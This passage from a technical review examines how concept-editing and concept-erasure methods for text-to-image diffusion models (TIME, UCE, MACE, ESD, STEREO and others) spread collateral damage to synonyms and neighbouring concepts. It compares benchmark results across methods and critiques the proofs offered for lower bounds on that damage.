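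Tuning $\lambda$ is not enough to separate the dogs on this list from their neighbors, because some neighbors are more similar to "dog" than some expressions for a dog are. Suppose that a picture changes once its embedding has received a certain share of the planned change, and that this share is the same for all concepts. Any $\lambda$ that changes pictures of "hound" then also changes those of cat, pig, wolf, fox, dingo and goat. If $\lambda$ is set to leave "cat" unchanged, the edit affects only "pooch", "pet dog" and "family dog".

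The example is an illustration and does not predict what a real edit does. CLIP's similarity score compares one vector per phrase. Arad and colleagues explain that this vector comes from the marker at the end of the text. Cross-attention instead receives a separate embedding for every word, and these are not scaled to length one. In "guide dog", one of those embeddings is for "dog" itself, so a real edit probably affects guide dogs more than the table suggests. The same goes for "raccoon dog", a different animal that the edit should leave unchanged, whose similarity as a phrase is only 0.718. The comparison is more informative for "hound" and "cat", which don't contain the edited word.

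The percentages also make an edit seem to spread more widely than it does. Even "hyena" receives about two thirds of the change, largely because nearly all the phrases are fairly similar in this space. The overlap between synonyms and neighbors matters more here than the size of any single shift.

### TIME's own test

Orgad and colleagues tested their method on TIMED, a dataset of 147 edits that they wrote for the purpose. Each edit comes with five prompts that should change and five that should not. One entry turns dogs green:

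| Role | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Edit | "A dog" becomes "A green dog" |
| Should change | Prompts for a bulldog, a chihuahua, a puppy, a dog in an angry mood and a dog drawn in pixels |
| Should not change | "A cat", "A bunny", "A hyena", "A fox", "A wolf" |

The first list contains subtypes and restyled versions of the edited prompt, but no descriptions such as "man's best friend". The second list contains only neighbors.

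An edit can't succeed if the generator can't draw the result. Orgad and colleagues prompted the unedited model directly for results such as green puppies, and dropped every entry for which CLIP recognized the requested attribute in fewer than 80% of the pictures. That left 104 entries. For each, they edited a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with $\lambda = 0.1$, generated 24 pictures per prompt, and used CLIP to determine whether each picture fitted the old or the new description better.

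| Model | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 10.5% | 12.3% | 90.1% |
| Unedited, with the attribute written into the prompt where it should appear | 98.1% | 94.7% | 90.1% |
| TIME | 88.1% | 69.0% | 68.3% |

Specificity can reach only about 90% here, because CLIP assigned the new description to roughly one in ten pictures of neighbors even before any edit. TIME scored almost 22 points below that because its edit also changed pictures of neighbors, yet it failed to change nearly a third of the pictures that should have changed.

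The size of the loss does not depend much on which model evaluates the images. When Arad and colleagues repeated the test with another CLIP model, TIME again lost about 20 points.

General measures of quality did not detect the damage, because few ordinary captions are about the neighbors of any one edited concept. When Orgad and colleagues used the edited models to generate pictures for 30,000 such captions, the pictures scored as realistic as before on the usual statistical measure and matched their captions almost as well.

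The neighbors' shifts add up when one matrix carries many edits. Orgad and colleagues applied 82 edits from TIMED at once, with $\lambda = 1000$. Efficacy was 89% and generality 75%, but specificity fell to 47%. Edits also affected neighbors when they used TIME to balance the genders the model draws for different professions. Editing "developer" to produce more women also produced more female CEOs, and professions with the same stereotypical gender tended to affect each other most. Orgad and colleagues note that it is debatable whether this side effect is undesirable, since the same shift can count as generality or as collateral loss, as it can for dog breeds.

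### What happens when λ changes

Orgad and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by running the method at eight settings on a separate validation set of eight edits. The results below are for the version they adopted, which edits both the key and the value matrices. It also uses augmentation, adding variants such as "A photo of a dog" to the prompts used to compute the edit.

| λ | Generality | Specificity |
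|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 65.1% | 62.3% |
| 0.1 | 67.8% | 65.4% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 64.5% |
| 10 | 65.9% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 62.5% | 67.2% |
| 1,000 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| 10,000 | 49.3% | 66.5% |
| 100,000 | 33.1% | 74.5% |

Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 100,000 halved generality and raised specificity by nine points. By $\lambda = 10{,}000$, generality had fallen by 18.5 points and specificity had risen by only 1.1, so nearly all of the specificity gain came in the last step, to 100,000. Orgad and colleagues describe this as a natural trade-off, but over most of the range generality fell with little gain in specificity.

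The pattern fits the formula, in which $\lambda$ weakens the edit for synonyms and neighbors alike. The values of $\lambda$ can't be compared with those in the dog example. With a single embedding of length one, $\lambda = 10{,}000$ would remove almost all of the edit, yet here generality was still 49%. Real word embeddings must be much longer than that, and each edit involves several of them.

A sweep like this can show that one setting alone does not remove the conflict, though even that conclusion rests on a small sample. Each score covers 40 prompts, five for each of eight edits, so one prompt going from always passing to always failing changes the score by 2.5 points. Chance could easily produce the 1.1-point difference, but the fall in generality is too large and steady to be an accident.

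The sweep cannot show that the conflict is unavoidable, and other rows of the same experiment are evidence against this. Without augmentation and at $\lambda = 0.01$, TIME reached the same 68.0% specificity as the adopted version at $\lambda = 1000$, but its generality was 64.6% instead of 57.0%. Editing only the value matrices, again without augmentation and at $\lambda = 0.01$, gave 73.3% specificity and 55.5% generality. Both results lie outside the adopted version's trade-off curve. ReFACT, which edits the text encoder instead of the cross-attention layers, achieved a still better trade-off on the same kind of edits. Proving a limit on all methods would require an argument that covers every possible edit, such as a lower bound on collateral loss.

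The averages also hide differences between edits. At the same $\lambda$, some edits in TIMED were too weak to affect related prompts and others were strong enough to spoil unrelated ones. When Orgad and colleagues searched for a suitable $\lambda$ for each profession in a separate experiment, the values ranged from 0.01 for "housekeeper" to 1,000,000 for "clerk". Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each edit could therefore raise both average scores. It would not help in a case like the dog list, where a neighbor is more similar to the target than some of the target's synonyms are.

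### From green dogs to no dogs

The calculation carries over to erasure with one substitution. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, introduced UCE, which erases a concept by sending its embedding to the output of a guide concept. To erase an artist's style, for example, the guide can be "art". In the one-embedding case with TIME's penalty, another embedding $c'$ then shifts by

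$$W(c_{\text{guide}} - c)\,\frac{c \cdot c'}{\lambda + |c|^2}.$$

The fraction of the planned change that reaches each synonym or neighbor is the same for an erasure as for a change of color. The planned change itself is different, and usually larger, because "dog" is further from "sky" than from "green dog". TIME's percentages, which measure how often a cat turns green, are therefore a poor guide to how often a cat would become unrecognizable after an erasure of "dog".

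Unrelated concepts can survive such an erasure well. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten objects one at a time without protecting any other concepts, in which case UCE's formula reduces to TIME's. On average, a classifier's accuracy on the erased object fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other nine rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. That would be hard to explain if every word received two thirds or more of the change, as in the dog example. But the ten included unrelated objects such as a church, a golf ball and a parachute, so the test provides almost no evidence about neighbors.

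What UCE adds to TIME is a list of concepts to protect. Gandikota and colleagues point out that TIME's penalty restrains changes in all directions equally, although a developer cares much more about some than about others. UCE replaces the penalty with terms that hold the outputs for the listed concepts steady:

$$\min_{W'} \sum_{i \in \text{erase}} \|W'c_i - k_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in \text{keep}} \|W'c_j - Wc_j\|^2 .$$

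UCE still includes a general penalty that protects the coordinate directions, because a list with fewer entries than the embedding space has dimensions may leave a matrix with no inverse. *Empty SPACE* includes a similar term for the same reason.

A long list of protected concepts can also protect concepts that are not on it. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists and protected at least 500 others, the styles of artists on neither list hardly changed. But protection did not prevent damage when they erased many more artists. In tests that divided 1,000 artists between the two lists, the model's images matched ordinary captions about as well as before when 50 artists were erased and only slightly less well when 100 were, but the images were much worse when 500 were erased.

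Protection works by changing how the edit measures similarity. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, show that when UCE erases $c$, a protected concept $p$ still shifts by the following fraction of the target's own shift:

$$\frac{\|\Delta p\|}{\|\Delta c\|} = \frac{|c^{\top}N^{-1}p|}{|c^{\top}N^{-1}c|}, \qquad N = cc^{\top} + \sum_{j \in \text{keep}} c_j c_j^{\top}.$$

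This is the ratio from the one-embedding case, except that the dot product now gives less weight to the protected concepts' directions. The ratio is smaller than before but rarely zero, because least squares finds the best compromise among the requirements and need not satisfy any of them exactly.

Zhang and colleagues' own method demands that the shift of every protected embedding be exactly zero and erases with whatever freedom remains. Applied to the dog example, this shows what protection can cost. Suppose "cat" is the only protected concept $p$, and its similarity to "dog" is $s = 0.912$. The target now receives the whole planned change, "cat" receives none, and any other expression $c'$ receives the fraction

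$$\frac{c \cdot c' - s\,(p \cdot c')}{1 - s^2}.$$

How much "guide dog" changes now depends on its similarity to "cat", which Xue and colleagues do not report. If that similarity were 0.80, "guide dog" would receive about 75% of the change, and if it were 0.90, only about 20%. Protecting a neighbor therefore also protects the synonyms that resemble it. It also makes the change to the matrix about 2.4 times as large as in an unprotected edit of the same strength, because "dog" shares all but a small part of its embedding with "cat". Neighbors that are not on the protected list may then be damaged more.

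The guarantee is not exact in practice either, because it covers a concept's embedding in one fixed form, and the embedding of "church" changes with its position in the prompt and the words before it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, accuracy on protected objects still fell by 2.4 points on average, compared with 6.7 for UCE. Accuracy on the erased objects ended at 0.8%, compared with 7.8% for UCE. Much of that 7.8% comes from "golf ball", since 56% of those pictures still passed as golf balls. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to UCE editing only the last word of a name, which left "golf" unchanged. In Gandikota and colleagues' own test, the golf ball figure was 0.8%, so the failure depends heavily on the set-up.

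More recent work also changes the similarity measure. Upman and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, remove the target along a direction that gives less weight to components the protected concepts need, but they don't require the shift in those concepts to be zero. The "guide dog" calculation suggests that such corrections can reduce generality, but Zhang and colleagues' results don't settle whether they do. Zhang and colleagues tested no synonyms, and nearly all their controls were unrelated objects. Their one near neighbor was "loudspeaker", with "cassette player" as the target, and neither UCE nor their own method harmed it on the newer generator FLUX.

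## A lower bound on collateral loss and its test on thirteen methods

Wang and colleagues argue that any edit that thoroughly erases a target concept must do a minimum amount of damage to other concepts, set by how much the target overlaps with them inside the model. Their proof has gaps that leave this theorem unestablished. They also ran thirteen methods on the same targets to test whether damage grows with overlap, and this experiment does not depend on the theorem.

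### Activation regions and their overlap

The argument looks at a single place in the network. Wang and colleagues take a cross-attention layer in the middle of the image-forming network, halfway through generation, and average its output over the picture. Each prompt $p$ then yields one list of numbers, its activation $\Phi_\theta(p)$, where $\theta$ stands for the original model and $\hat\theta$ for the edited one. The activation region $\mathcal{R}_c$ of a concept $c$ consists of the activations of all prompts whose pictures show $c$. Isolated points have no volume, so the definition puts a ball of radius $\rho$ around each of them to form the enlarged region $\mathcal{R}_c^{(\rho)}$. The entanglement coefficient of a target $u$ is the share of its enlarged region that also belongs to other concepts:

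$$\kappa = \frac{\text{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)} \cap \bigcup_{c' \neq u} \mathcal{R}_{c'}^{(\rho)}\big)}{\text{vol}\big(\mathcal{R}_u^{(\rho)}\big)} .$$

Nobody can compute such volumes in so many dimensions, so Wang and colleagues estimate $\kappa$ from samples. They run the same 50 prompts for each concept, changing only the concept word. For each target, they start with ten plausible neighbors and keep those whose average activation is close to the target's. The estimate is the share of the target's samples that have a neighbor's sample within distance $\rho$, where $\rho$ is the typical distance between two of the target's samples. It is 0.89 for dog, 0.82 for bear, 0.81 for horse, 0.77 for cat and 0.27 for castle.

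The order of the five targets is fairly stable across layers and generation steps, but their $\kappa$ values vary. At step 10 of 50, castle's $\kappa$ is 0.77, close to the animals' values.

An erasure is $\varepsilon$-robust if no prompt at all produces the target with a probability above $\varepsilon$. This one number covers efficacy, generality and robustness together. An erasure achieves $\gamma$-preservation if the activations of prompts for other concepts move by less than $\gamma$ on average:

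$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_{-u}}\,\big\|\Phi_{\hat\theta}(p) - \Phi_\theta(p)\big\| < \gamma .$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{-u}$ is the distribution over prompts obtained by choosing one of the other concepts uniformly at random and then one of its prompts. The quantity $\gamma$ measures changes inside the network but does not directly measure changes in the pictures.

### The theorem and its proof

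The theorem rests on two stated assumptions. One is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the output can change. If an activation moves by a distance $d$, the probability that the picture shows a given concept changes by at most $L \cdot d$, and the same holds between any two prompts and between the original and the edited model. The other is that an $\varepsilon$-robust edit moves every activation in the target's region by at least some distance $\Delta > 0$. The conclusion is

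$$\gamma \;\ge\; \kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L} .$$

Suppose the target is "dog". The proof starts with a prompt that produced a dog with probability 1 before the edit. After the edit, that probability is at most $\varepsilon$. For the probability to fall by at least $1-\varepsilon$, the activation must move at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$, so every activation in the dog region moves at least that far.

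The proof then assumes that at least a share $\kappa$ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in the part of the dog region that other concepts also occupy. Since these activations lie inside the enlarged dog region, the proof treats them as moving by at least $(1-\varepsilon)/L$ too. Even if the activations for the remaining prompts don't move, the average movement is at least $\kappa(1-\varepsilon)/L$, and $\gamma$ is at least as large as this average.

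Wang and colleagues estimate $L$ at 0.174. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, every dog activation must move by at least $0.95/0.174 = 5.5$. The minimum for $\gamma$ is $0.89 \times 5.5 = 4.9$ for dog and $0.27 \times 5.5 = 1.5$ for castle. A developer who tolerates an average movement of 2 could not get $\varepsilon$ below $1 - 0.174 \times 2/0.89 = 0.61$ for dog, but the formula would set no limit for castle. For comparison, six methods that erased "horse" moved the activations of horse prompts by about 6 to 16.

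### Where the proof falls short

The coefficient $\kappa$ is the share of the target's region that other concepts cover, but the proof requires the share of the other concepts' prompts that fall into this overlap. In the full proof, Wang and colleagues assume the step from one share to the other and say that it holds when each concept's activations spread roughly evenly over its region. Their figures for horse show that even spreading is not enough. Mare covers 78% of the horse samples, pony 72%, stallion 66%, donkey 41%, foal 38%, zebra 30% and mule 22%, and together they cover 81%. If all regions are equally large and evenly filled, then on average 50% of the prompts for these seven neighbors fall into the overlap. But the theorem averages over all 64 other concepts in the experiment's vocabulary, and the remaining 57 hardly overlap with horse, so the share drops to about 5%. This lowers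 the minimum for horse from 4.4 to 0.3, and every unrelated concept added to the vocabulary would lower it further.

Volumes can also overlap where no prompt falls. If the closest dog and wolf activations are $1.5\rho$ apart, the balls around them intersect, but no wolf prompt lies inside the enlarged dog region.

Even a donkey prompt inside the enlarged horse region need not move. The proof establishes a minimum movement for prompts that produced horses, then uses continuity to extend it to everything within $\rho$ of them. But a continuous quantity can fall from 5.5 to zero over a short distance. If one prompt always produces a horse and another never does, their probabilities differ by 1, so the Lipschitz assumption requires their activations to be at least $1/L = 5.7$ apart. This is slightly more than the 5.5 that the horse prompt must move, which leaves room for the movement to fall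 to zero between them.

To see the gap, suppose an idealized edit redirects every prompt that could produce a horse to "a clear sky" and leaves all other prompts alone. Both stated assumptions hold, because a redirected prompt behaves exactly as the sky prompt did in the original model. No prompt produces a horse any more, so $\varepsilon = 0$, and the activations for donkeys do not change, however large $\kappa$ is. No existing method sorts prompts this well, but Wang and colleagues claim the bound holds for any mechanism, including interventions during generation, and an edit that distinguishes two prompts can change the activations for one without changing those for the other.

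A sound version of the theorem would have to limit how sharply an edit's effect can differ between nearby activations. If the movement can change by at most $M$ per unit of distance, prompts within $\rho$ of the horse region must move by at least $\Delta - M\rho$, which is positive only when $M < \Delta/\rho$. Closed-form edits have such a limit in the space of text embeddings, since a single edit shifts every embedding in proportion to its similarity to the target's, so the theorem's intuition fits them well. It may not apply to methods that draw sharper distinctions.

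The constant $L$ has to hold for every concept, every pair of prompts and both models, so one place where pictures change abruptly weakens the bound everywhere. Wang and colleagues estimated it from pairs of prompts in the unedited model only, whereas the proof uses it to compare the original model with the edited one. The steepest change in a sample is at most the true $L$, so the real bound is no higher than the figures above. SEOT, a method that changes the prompt's embedding during generation, removed the castle from 98% of the pictures that should have shown one, yet its effect was too small to measure at one of the layers Wang and colleagues probed. If horses and castles can vanish with so little change at that layer, $L$ must be very large there and the bound close to zero.

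Large movements do not always cause damage, because the Lipschitz assumption limits how much a picture can change when its activation moves a given distance but allows the activation to move a long way with no change in the picture. In the tests with "dog" as the target, ESD moved the neighbors' activations by 235 on average and STEREO by 257, in the units of a later layer. Yet ESD preserved nearly all of the neighbors' accuracy and STEREO almost none of it. With "castle", ESD moved the neighbors further than STEREO did (128 against 76) but preserved 83% of their accuracy, compared with STEREO's 32%.

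STEREO's apparent close agreement with the formula depends on combining measurements from two different layers. If a method sits exactly on the bound, the neighbors' movement divided by $\kappa$ should be the same for every target. For STEREO it nearly is when the movements come from the later layer and $\kappa$ from the middle one, and the values of $L$ that would put STEREO on the bound then lie between 0.0032 and 0.0035. But the theorem requires both quantities from the same layer. With $\kappa$ from the later layer, where it is 0.39 for castle and 0.36 for cat, the implied $L$ ranges from 0.0015 to 0.0050.

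### Thirteen methods on five targets

Wang and colleagues erased each of the five targets from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested the edited models with four families of prompts. Direct prompts name the target. Indirect prompts use words, such as "moat" and "drawbridge" for castle, that often accompany the target in captions from LAION, a large collection of web images. A third family names neighbors, and the fourth names unrelated controls. Each model generated 100 images from direct prompts, 100 to 235 from indirect ones and 50 for each neighbor and control.

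A CLIP model then gave every picture one of 65 labels. Erasure is the share of pictures from direct prompts that did not get the target's label, and indirect recovery is the share from indirect prompts that did. Neighbor preservation divides the edited model's accuracy on each neighbor by the original model's and averages the results. Control preservation does the same for unrelated concepts. The table gives averages over the targets, in percent:

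| Method | How it works | Erasure | Indirect recovery | Neighbors | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | closed-form edit | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| RECE | closed-form edit, repeated for embeddings that revive the target | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| ESD | fine-tuning away from the target | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| EDiff | fine-tuning that balances erasing and keeping | 79.4 | 17.4 | 73.4 | 95.8 |
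| SalUn | fine-tuning of the weights most relevant to the target | 93.7 | 12.8 | 58.4 | 90.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | fine-tuning against evasive prompts | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| STEREO | fine-tuning against evasive prompts | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 | 70.8 |
| SEOT | changes the prompt's embedding during generation | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 | 98.7 |
| SAFREE | filters the prompt's embeddings during generation | 91.4 | 8.4 | 64.7 | 85.7 |
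| SLD | steers each denoising step away from the target | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 | 89.1 |
| SAeUron | switches off internal features tied to the target | 78.4 | 27.6 | 59.0 | 89.2 |

The remaining two methods use fine-tuning and are designed to protect other concepts. TRUST, which changes only the neurons most associated with the target, scored 94.2 for erasure and 76.4 for neighbors. CPE, which trains small add-on modules, scored 99.6 for erasure and 71.9 for neighbors. SAeUron's averages leave out castle, for which it has no features.

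No method averaged both more than 90 on erasure and more than 80 on neighbor preservation. This is good evidence that the two goals conflict in present methods, including those built to avoid the conflict. It is only weak evidence of a fixed limit, because both thresholds are round numbers and TRUST missed the preservation threshold by less than four points. Among the methods that erased at least 99% of the target, neighbor preservation ranged from 18.0 to 71.9, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable.

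The same holds for single targets. On cat, AdvUnlearn erased 100% with no indirect recovery and preserved 72.4% of the neighbors' accuracy, while STEREO erased 93% with 7% indirect recovery and preserved 27.6%. On bear, both methods erased at least 99% with indirect recovery of 2% or less, but AdvUnlearn preserved 67.4% and STEREO 13.8%. If a minimum loss exists for these two targets, it is at most about a third of the neighbors' accuracy.

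STEREO's low scores may also be partly due to how Wang and colleagues ran it. In *STEREO*, Srivatsan describes a method that largely preserves the model's other abilities by using an anchor concept to limit the damage. The settings Wang and colleagues list for STEREO include no anchor.

### Does damage grow with κ?

STEREO erased all five targets almost completely, so its results can be compared across targets at roughly equal erasure strength. Its neighbor preservation fell as $\kappa$ rose, from 31.96% for castle to 27.60% for cat, 14.71% for horse, 13.75% for bear and 1.81% for dog. AdvUnlearn's scores fell in the same order, from 83.1% to 63.1%. ESD instead preserved neighbors best on dog, the target with the highest $\kappa$, but it also erased dog less fully than most of the other targets.

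Wang and colleagues added five targets with intermediate values of $\kappa$ and tested EDiff, ESD, SalUn and STEREO on them. Averaged over the four methods, neighbor preservation was 65.0% for snake ($\kappa = 0.37$), 62.0% for fish (0.52), 61.7% for tree (0.63), 61.3% for butterfly (0.66) and 58.8% for car (0.83). Preservation falls as $\kappa$ rises, as predicted, but only by about six points while $\kappa$ more than doubles. This is far from the proportional relationship in the formula. A lower bound does not require damage to be proportional, but the small drop means that $\kappa$ is of little use for predicting how these methods' results will differ between most pairs of targets.

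Results for single targets are available for seven of the thirteen methods on the first five targets and for four methods on the further ones. In these results, only SEOT and AdvUnlearn on castle and ESD on snake passed both thresholds. Castle and snake have the lowest $\kappa$ of all the targets, so Wang and colleagues suggest measuring $\kappa$ before erasing a target to learn whether a clean erasure is possible. Single-target results for the other six methods could change this pattern. TRUST's averages and the spread around them imply that it passed both thresholds on at least one of the first five targets, but don't show which. Two of the three successes are also doubtful, because the thresholds ignore indirect prompts. The unedited model produced a castle for only 9.5% of indirect prompts, and SEOT lowered this to 6.5%. For snake, the rate was 6.0% before ESD's erasure and 6.8% after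 it. Of the three, only AdvUnlearn's erasure of castle, with 1% indirect recovery, was clean on every measure.

### Neighbors that are kinds of the target

The neighbors of dog in this experiment are all kinds of dog, so their loss can also count as generality. The same applies to kitten, foal, mare and grizzly, which are neighbors of the other animal targets. For each of the ten targets, the table below gives the number of neighbors that are kinds of the target, including young animals, and STEREO's neighbor preservation.

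| Target | κ | Neighbors that are kinds of the target | Neighbor preservation, STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|
| castle | 0.27 | 0 of 6 | 32.0% |
| snake | 0.37 | 7 of 7 | 25.1% |
| fish | 0.52 | 8 of 8 | 23.2% |
| tree | 0.63 | 6 of 6 | 26.6% |
| butterfly | 0.66 | 5 of 7 | 19.2% |
| cat | 0.77 | 1 of 5 | 27.6% |
| horse | 0.81 | 4 of 7 | 14.7% |
| bear | 0.82 | 4 of 5 | 13.8% |
| car | 0.83 | 7 of 7 | 16.0% |
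| dog | 0.89 | 5 of 5 | 1.8% |

The five original targets have the same order whether ranked by $\kappa$ or by the share of their neighbors that are subtypes: castle, cat, horse, bear, dog. We therefore cannot tell the two explanations apart from these targets alone, but the five further targets help to some extent. Every neighbor of snake is a kind of snake, yet STEREO preserved 25% of the accuracy on these neighbors, compared with 2% for dog breeds. Over all ten targets, the rank correlation between $\kappa$ and STEREO's neighbor preservation is −0.81. So $\kappa$ carries information beyond the choice of labels, though for snakes, trees and cars it may mostly predict how thoroughly an erasure reaches subtypes.

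Wang and colleagues report preservation only as an average over each concept's neighbors, but the averages set upper limits for the neighbors that are distinct species. Cat's five neighbors are kitten and four other species: lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah. STEREO's average preservation for the five was 27.6%, so even if kittens had vanished completely, the other four could have averaged no more than $27.6 \times 5/4 = 34.5\%$. The same calculation for horse gives at most 34.3% for donkey, zebra and mule together. Sample pictures after STEREO's erasure of "horse" also show badly degraded donkeys. STEREO therefore damaged concepts that no sensible definition would count as cats or horses. Whether the damage grows with $\kappa$ is less clear once subtypes are set aside, because castle's neighbors, none of which are castles in the ordinary sense, kept 32%.

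Whether AdvUnlearn passes could depend on the choice of labels. After erasing "cat", it preserved an average of 72.4% across kittens and four wild species. If kittens scored 0%, the wild species averaged 90.5%, and the method would easily pass both thresholds, with no indirect recovery. If kittens scored 100%, the wild species averaged 65.5%, and it would fail. A table of results by neighbor would settle this.

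The labels affect the erasure scores too. The judge chooses among "dog", "labrador" and "husky", so a clear labrador drawn for "a dog" can count as a successful erasure. This may be one reason only 27% of the unedited model's indirect pictures for dog got the target's label, compared with 96% for cat. Wang and colleagues checked the judge on 500 labeled pictures, and it recognized 97% of the targets, but the check only tested whether it could tell dogs, cats, bears, horses and castles apart.

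Disputed concept boundaries can't explain why erasing one person's face damages another's, since nobody would count one person as a kind of another. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) finds such losses in the robust methods it examines, which can preserve broad, general concepts but not close peers, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama.

### Other generators and other training

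The conflict looks different on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Wang and colleagues tested only ESD there, on three targets:

| Target on SDXL | κ | Erasure | Neighbor preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.65 | 99% | 90.9% |
| castle | 0.72 | 91% | 85.0% |
| dog | 0.92 | 77% | 77.1% |

Preservation again falls as $\kappa$ rises. But cat and castle both pass the thresholds of 90 and 80, whereas on the older model ESD passed them for no target with $\kappa$ above 0.37. Failure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore weak evidence of what is possible on another generator, although the results include no indirect prompts and so do not show that these erasures generalize. Castle's $\kappa$ rose from 0.27 to 0.72 between the two models, so entanglement is a property of the trained model, not of the concept alone.

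On FLUX, neighboring concepts kept only 35.6% of their accuracy after ESD erased dog, 37.8% after it erased cat and 40.5% after it erased castle, while unrelated controls kept at least 95%. So the selective damage to neighbors also occurs in newer designs. It is unknown whether the damage follows $\kappa$ on FLUX, because the substitute measure used there was near 1 even for an airplane and a teapot. The figures also can't be used to rank the three generators, because ESD tuned different layers with different settings on each.

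Wang and colleagues also looked for overlap in the text encoders. With the same estimator, nine of ten concepts overlapped completely in SDXL's CLIP embeddings. None of the five targets overlapped with its neighbors in T5, the main text encoder of FLUX, yet erasure on FLUX still damaged the neighbors. Similar text embeddings are enough to make a closed-form edit spread, but neighbors can evidently also become entangled later, during image generation.

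None of these comparisons changes entanglement while holding the rest fixed. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, came closer with language models. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia text and steered what each model learned about biology into a small group of weights for between 0% and 100% of the training steps. The longer they did this, the further the model's representations of biology moved away from those of other topics. They then removed biology from each model with three unlearning methods. When the models had forgotten biology equally, the most entangled ones lost about four times as much on other topics as the most disentangled ones under two of the methods, and 1.3 times as much under the third, where the margins of error overlapped.

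This result is the best evidence that entanglement causes collateral loss, although Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. It also shows that developers can reduce the loss by training a model differently. Upman reports a matching pattern for image generators. The correction that protects other concepts helped most where the target had a component that could be separated from them, and more entangled targets still showed the trade-off.

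### The information-theoretic bound

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, reach a similar conclusion by another route. Let $C$ be 1 if a prompt contains the target and 0 if it does not, and let $X$ be the picture. The mutual information $I(C;X)$ measures how much the picture reveals about $C$. Their method, SCORE, trains the generator against a classifier that predicts $C$ from the picture, aiming to bring $I(C;X)$ to zero. This requires more than the target's absence. If "a dog on a lawn" yields an empty lawn, and other prompts seldom do, an empty lawn is still evidence that the prompt mentioned a dog.

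Two of their theorems concern the conflict between erasing and preserving. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}}$ for the change in pictures from prompts without the target, they state that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}} + \alpha\, I(C;X) \ge \beta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{fid}} \ge f(\mathcal{E}(c)),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, $f$ is an increasing function and $\mathcal{E}(c)$ measures how entangled the target is. Fu and colleagues support both only with short sketches, which appeal to a model's limited capacity and shared weights. They derive neither the constants nor the function, so nobody can calculate a minimum loss from these formulas.

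The first inequality is also false as a claim about every erasure method. An edit that replaces each prompt containing the target with a randomly chosen neutral one makes $I(C;X)$ zero and leaves all neutral prompts unchanged, so the left-hand side is zero. The second inequality has a problem in its definition of $\mathcal{E}(c)$, which Fu and colleagues define as the information about $C$ in pictures from prompts that do not mention the target. Read literally, $C$ is 0 for all of these pictures, so there is no information about it to measure, and every concept would have an entanglement of zero.

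Some of the supporting results also fail. One theorem gives an upper bound on the leakage of $\log\frac{1}{1-2e}$, where $e$ is the error rate of the best possible classifier. When the classifier is always right, $e = 0$ and the bound is zero, even though the picture reveals $C$ completely. When the classifier can only guess, $e = 0.5$ and the bound is infinite. The proof treats Fano's inequality as an upper bound on the leakage, but here it gives a lower bound. According to another theorem, erasing several concepts one by one also erases them jointly. Two coin tosses are a counterexample, because whether they match reveals nothing about either toss alone but does reveal something about the pair.

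Little more than the starting point remains proved, namely that two identical distributions of pictures carry no information about $C$. The experiments don't make up for the missing proof, because they measure general picture quality rather than whether neighboring concepts survive.

A limit with an actual proof exists for a related task. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) considers a finite set of representations $X$, such as word embeddings, and an attribute $A$ to hide. An erasure function turns $X$ into $Z$ without access to $A$. If $Z$ reveals nothing about $A$, the chain rule for information gives

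$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X \mid A) = I(Z;X \mid A) \le H(X \mid A),$$

where $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $A$ is known. Take eight equally common words, two for dogs and six for other things. Naming one of them takes 3 bits, and $H(X \mid A)$ is $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \log_2 6 = 2.19$ bits. The unavoidable loss is the remaining 0.81 bits, which is exactly the information about whether the word means a dog.

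This bound cannot simply replace the other two. It applies when the goal is to hide whether something is a dog, which requires "wolf" to share some of its new representations with dogs. An image generator only has to stop drawing dogs, and its treatment of wolves can still differ from its treatment of dogs by any amount.

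## Comparisons on synonyms and neighboring concepts

No theorem yet gives a usable minimum for collateral loss, so the best way to estimate it is to compare methods on the same targets. Lu and colleagues set the pattern for these comparisons in 2024 by scoring erasures separately on generality and specificity. They also proposed a cause for each kind of failure and designed their method, MACE, to avoid both.

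### Traces in other words and shared early steps

MACE argues that editing only the target's name is too narrow, because the other words in the prompt still carry traces of the target. It therefore starts with a closed-form edit of the cross-attention matrices. If the target is "dog", for example, this edit makes "lawn" in "a dog on a lawn" produce roughly the same key and value as "lawn" in "a sky on a lawn". MACE then generates eight pictures of the target, marks where the object appears in them, and trains a small add-on module that lowers the attention weight of the target's name in those regions.

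An erasure can be too broad because similar concepts share the early steps of denoising. A portrait of the actor Paul Walker starts as a vague outline that could become almost any face, and his identity emerges only later. An edit that changes the early steps for "Paul Walker" can also affect images of Paul Wesley, another actor with the same first name. To avoid this, MACE trains mostly at noise levels between 200 and 400, on a scale where 1,000 is pure noise.

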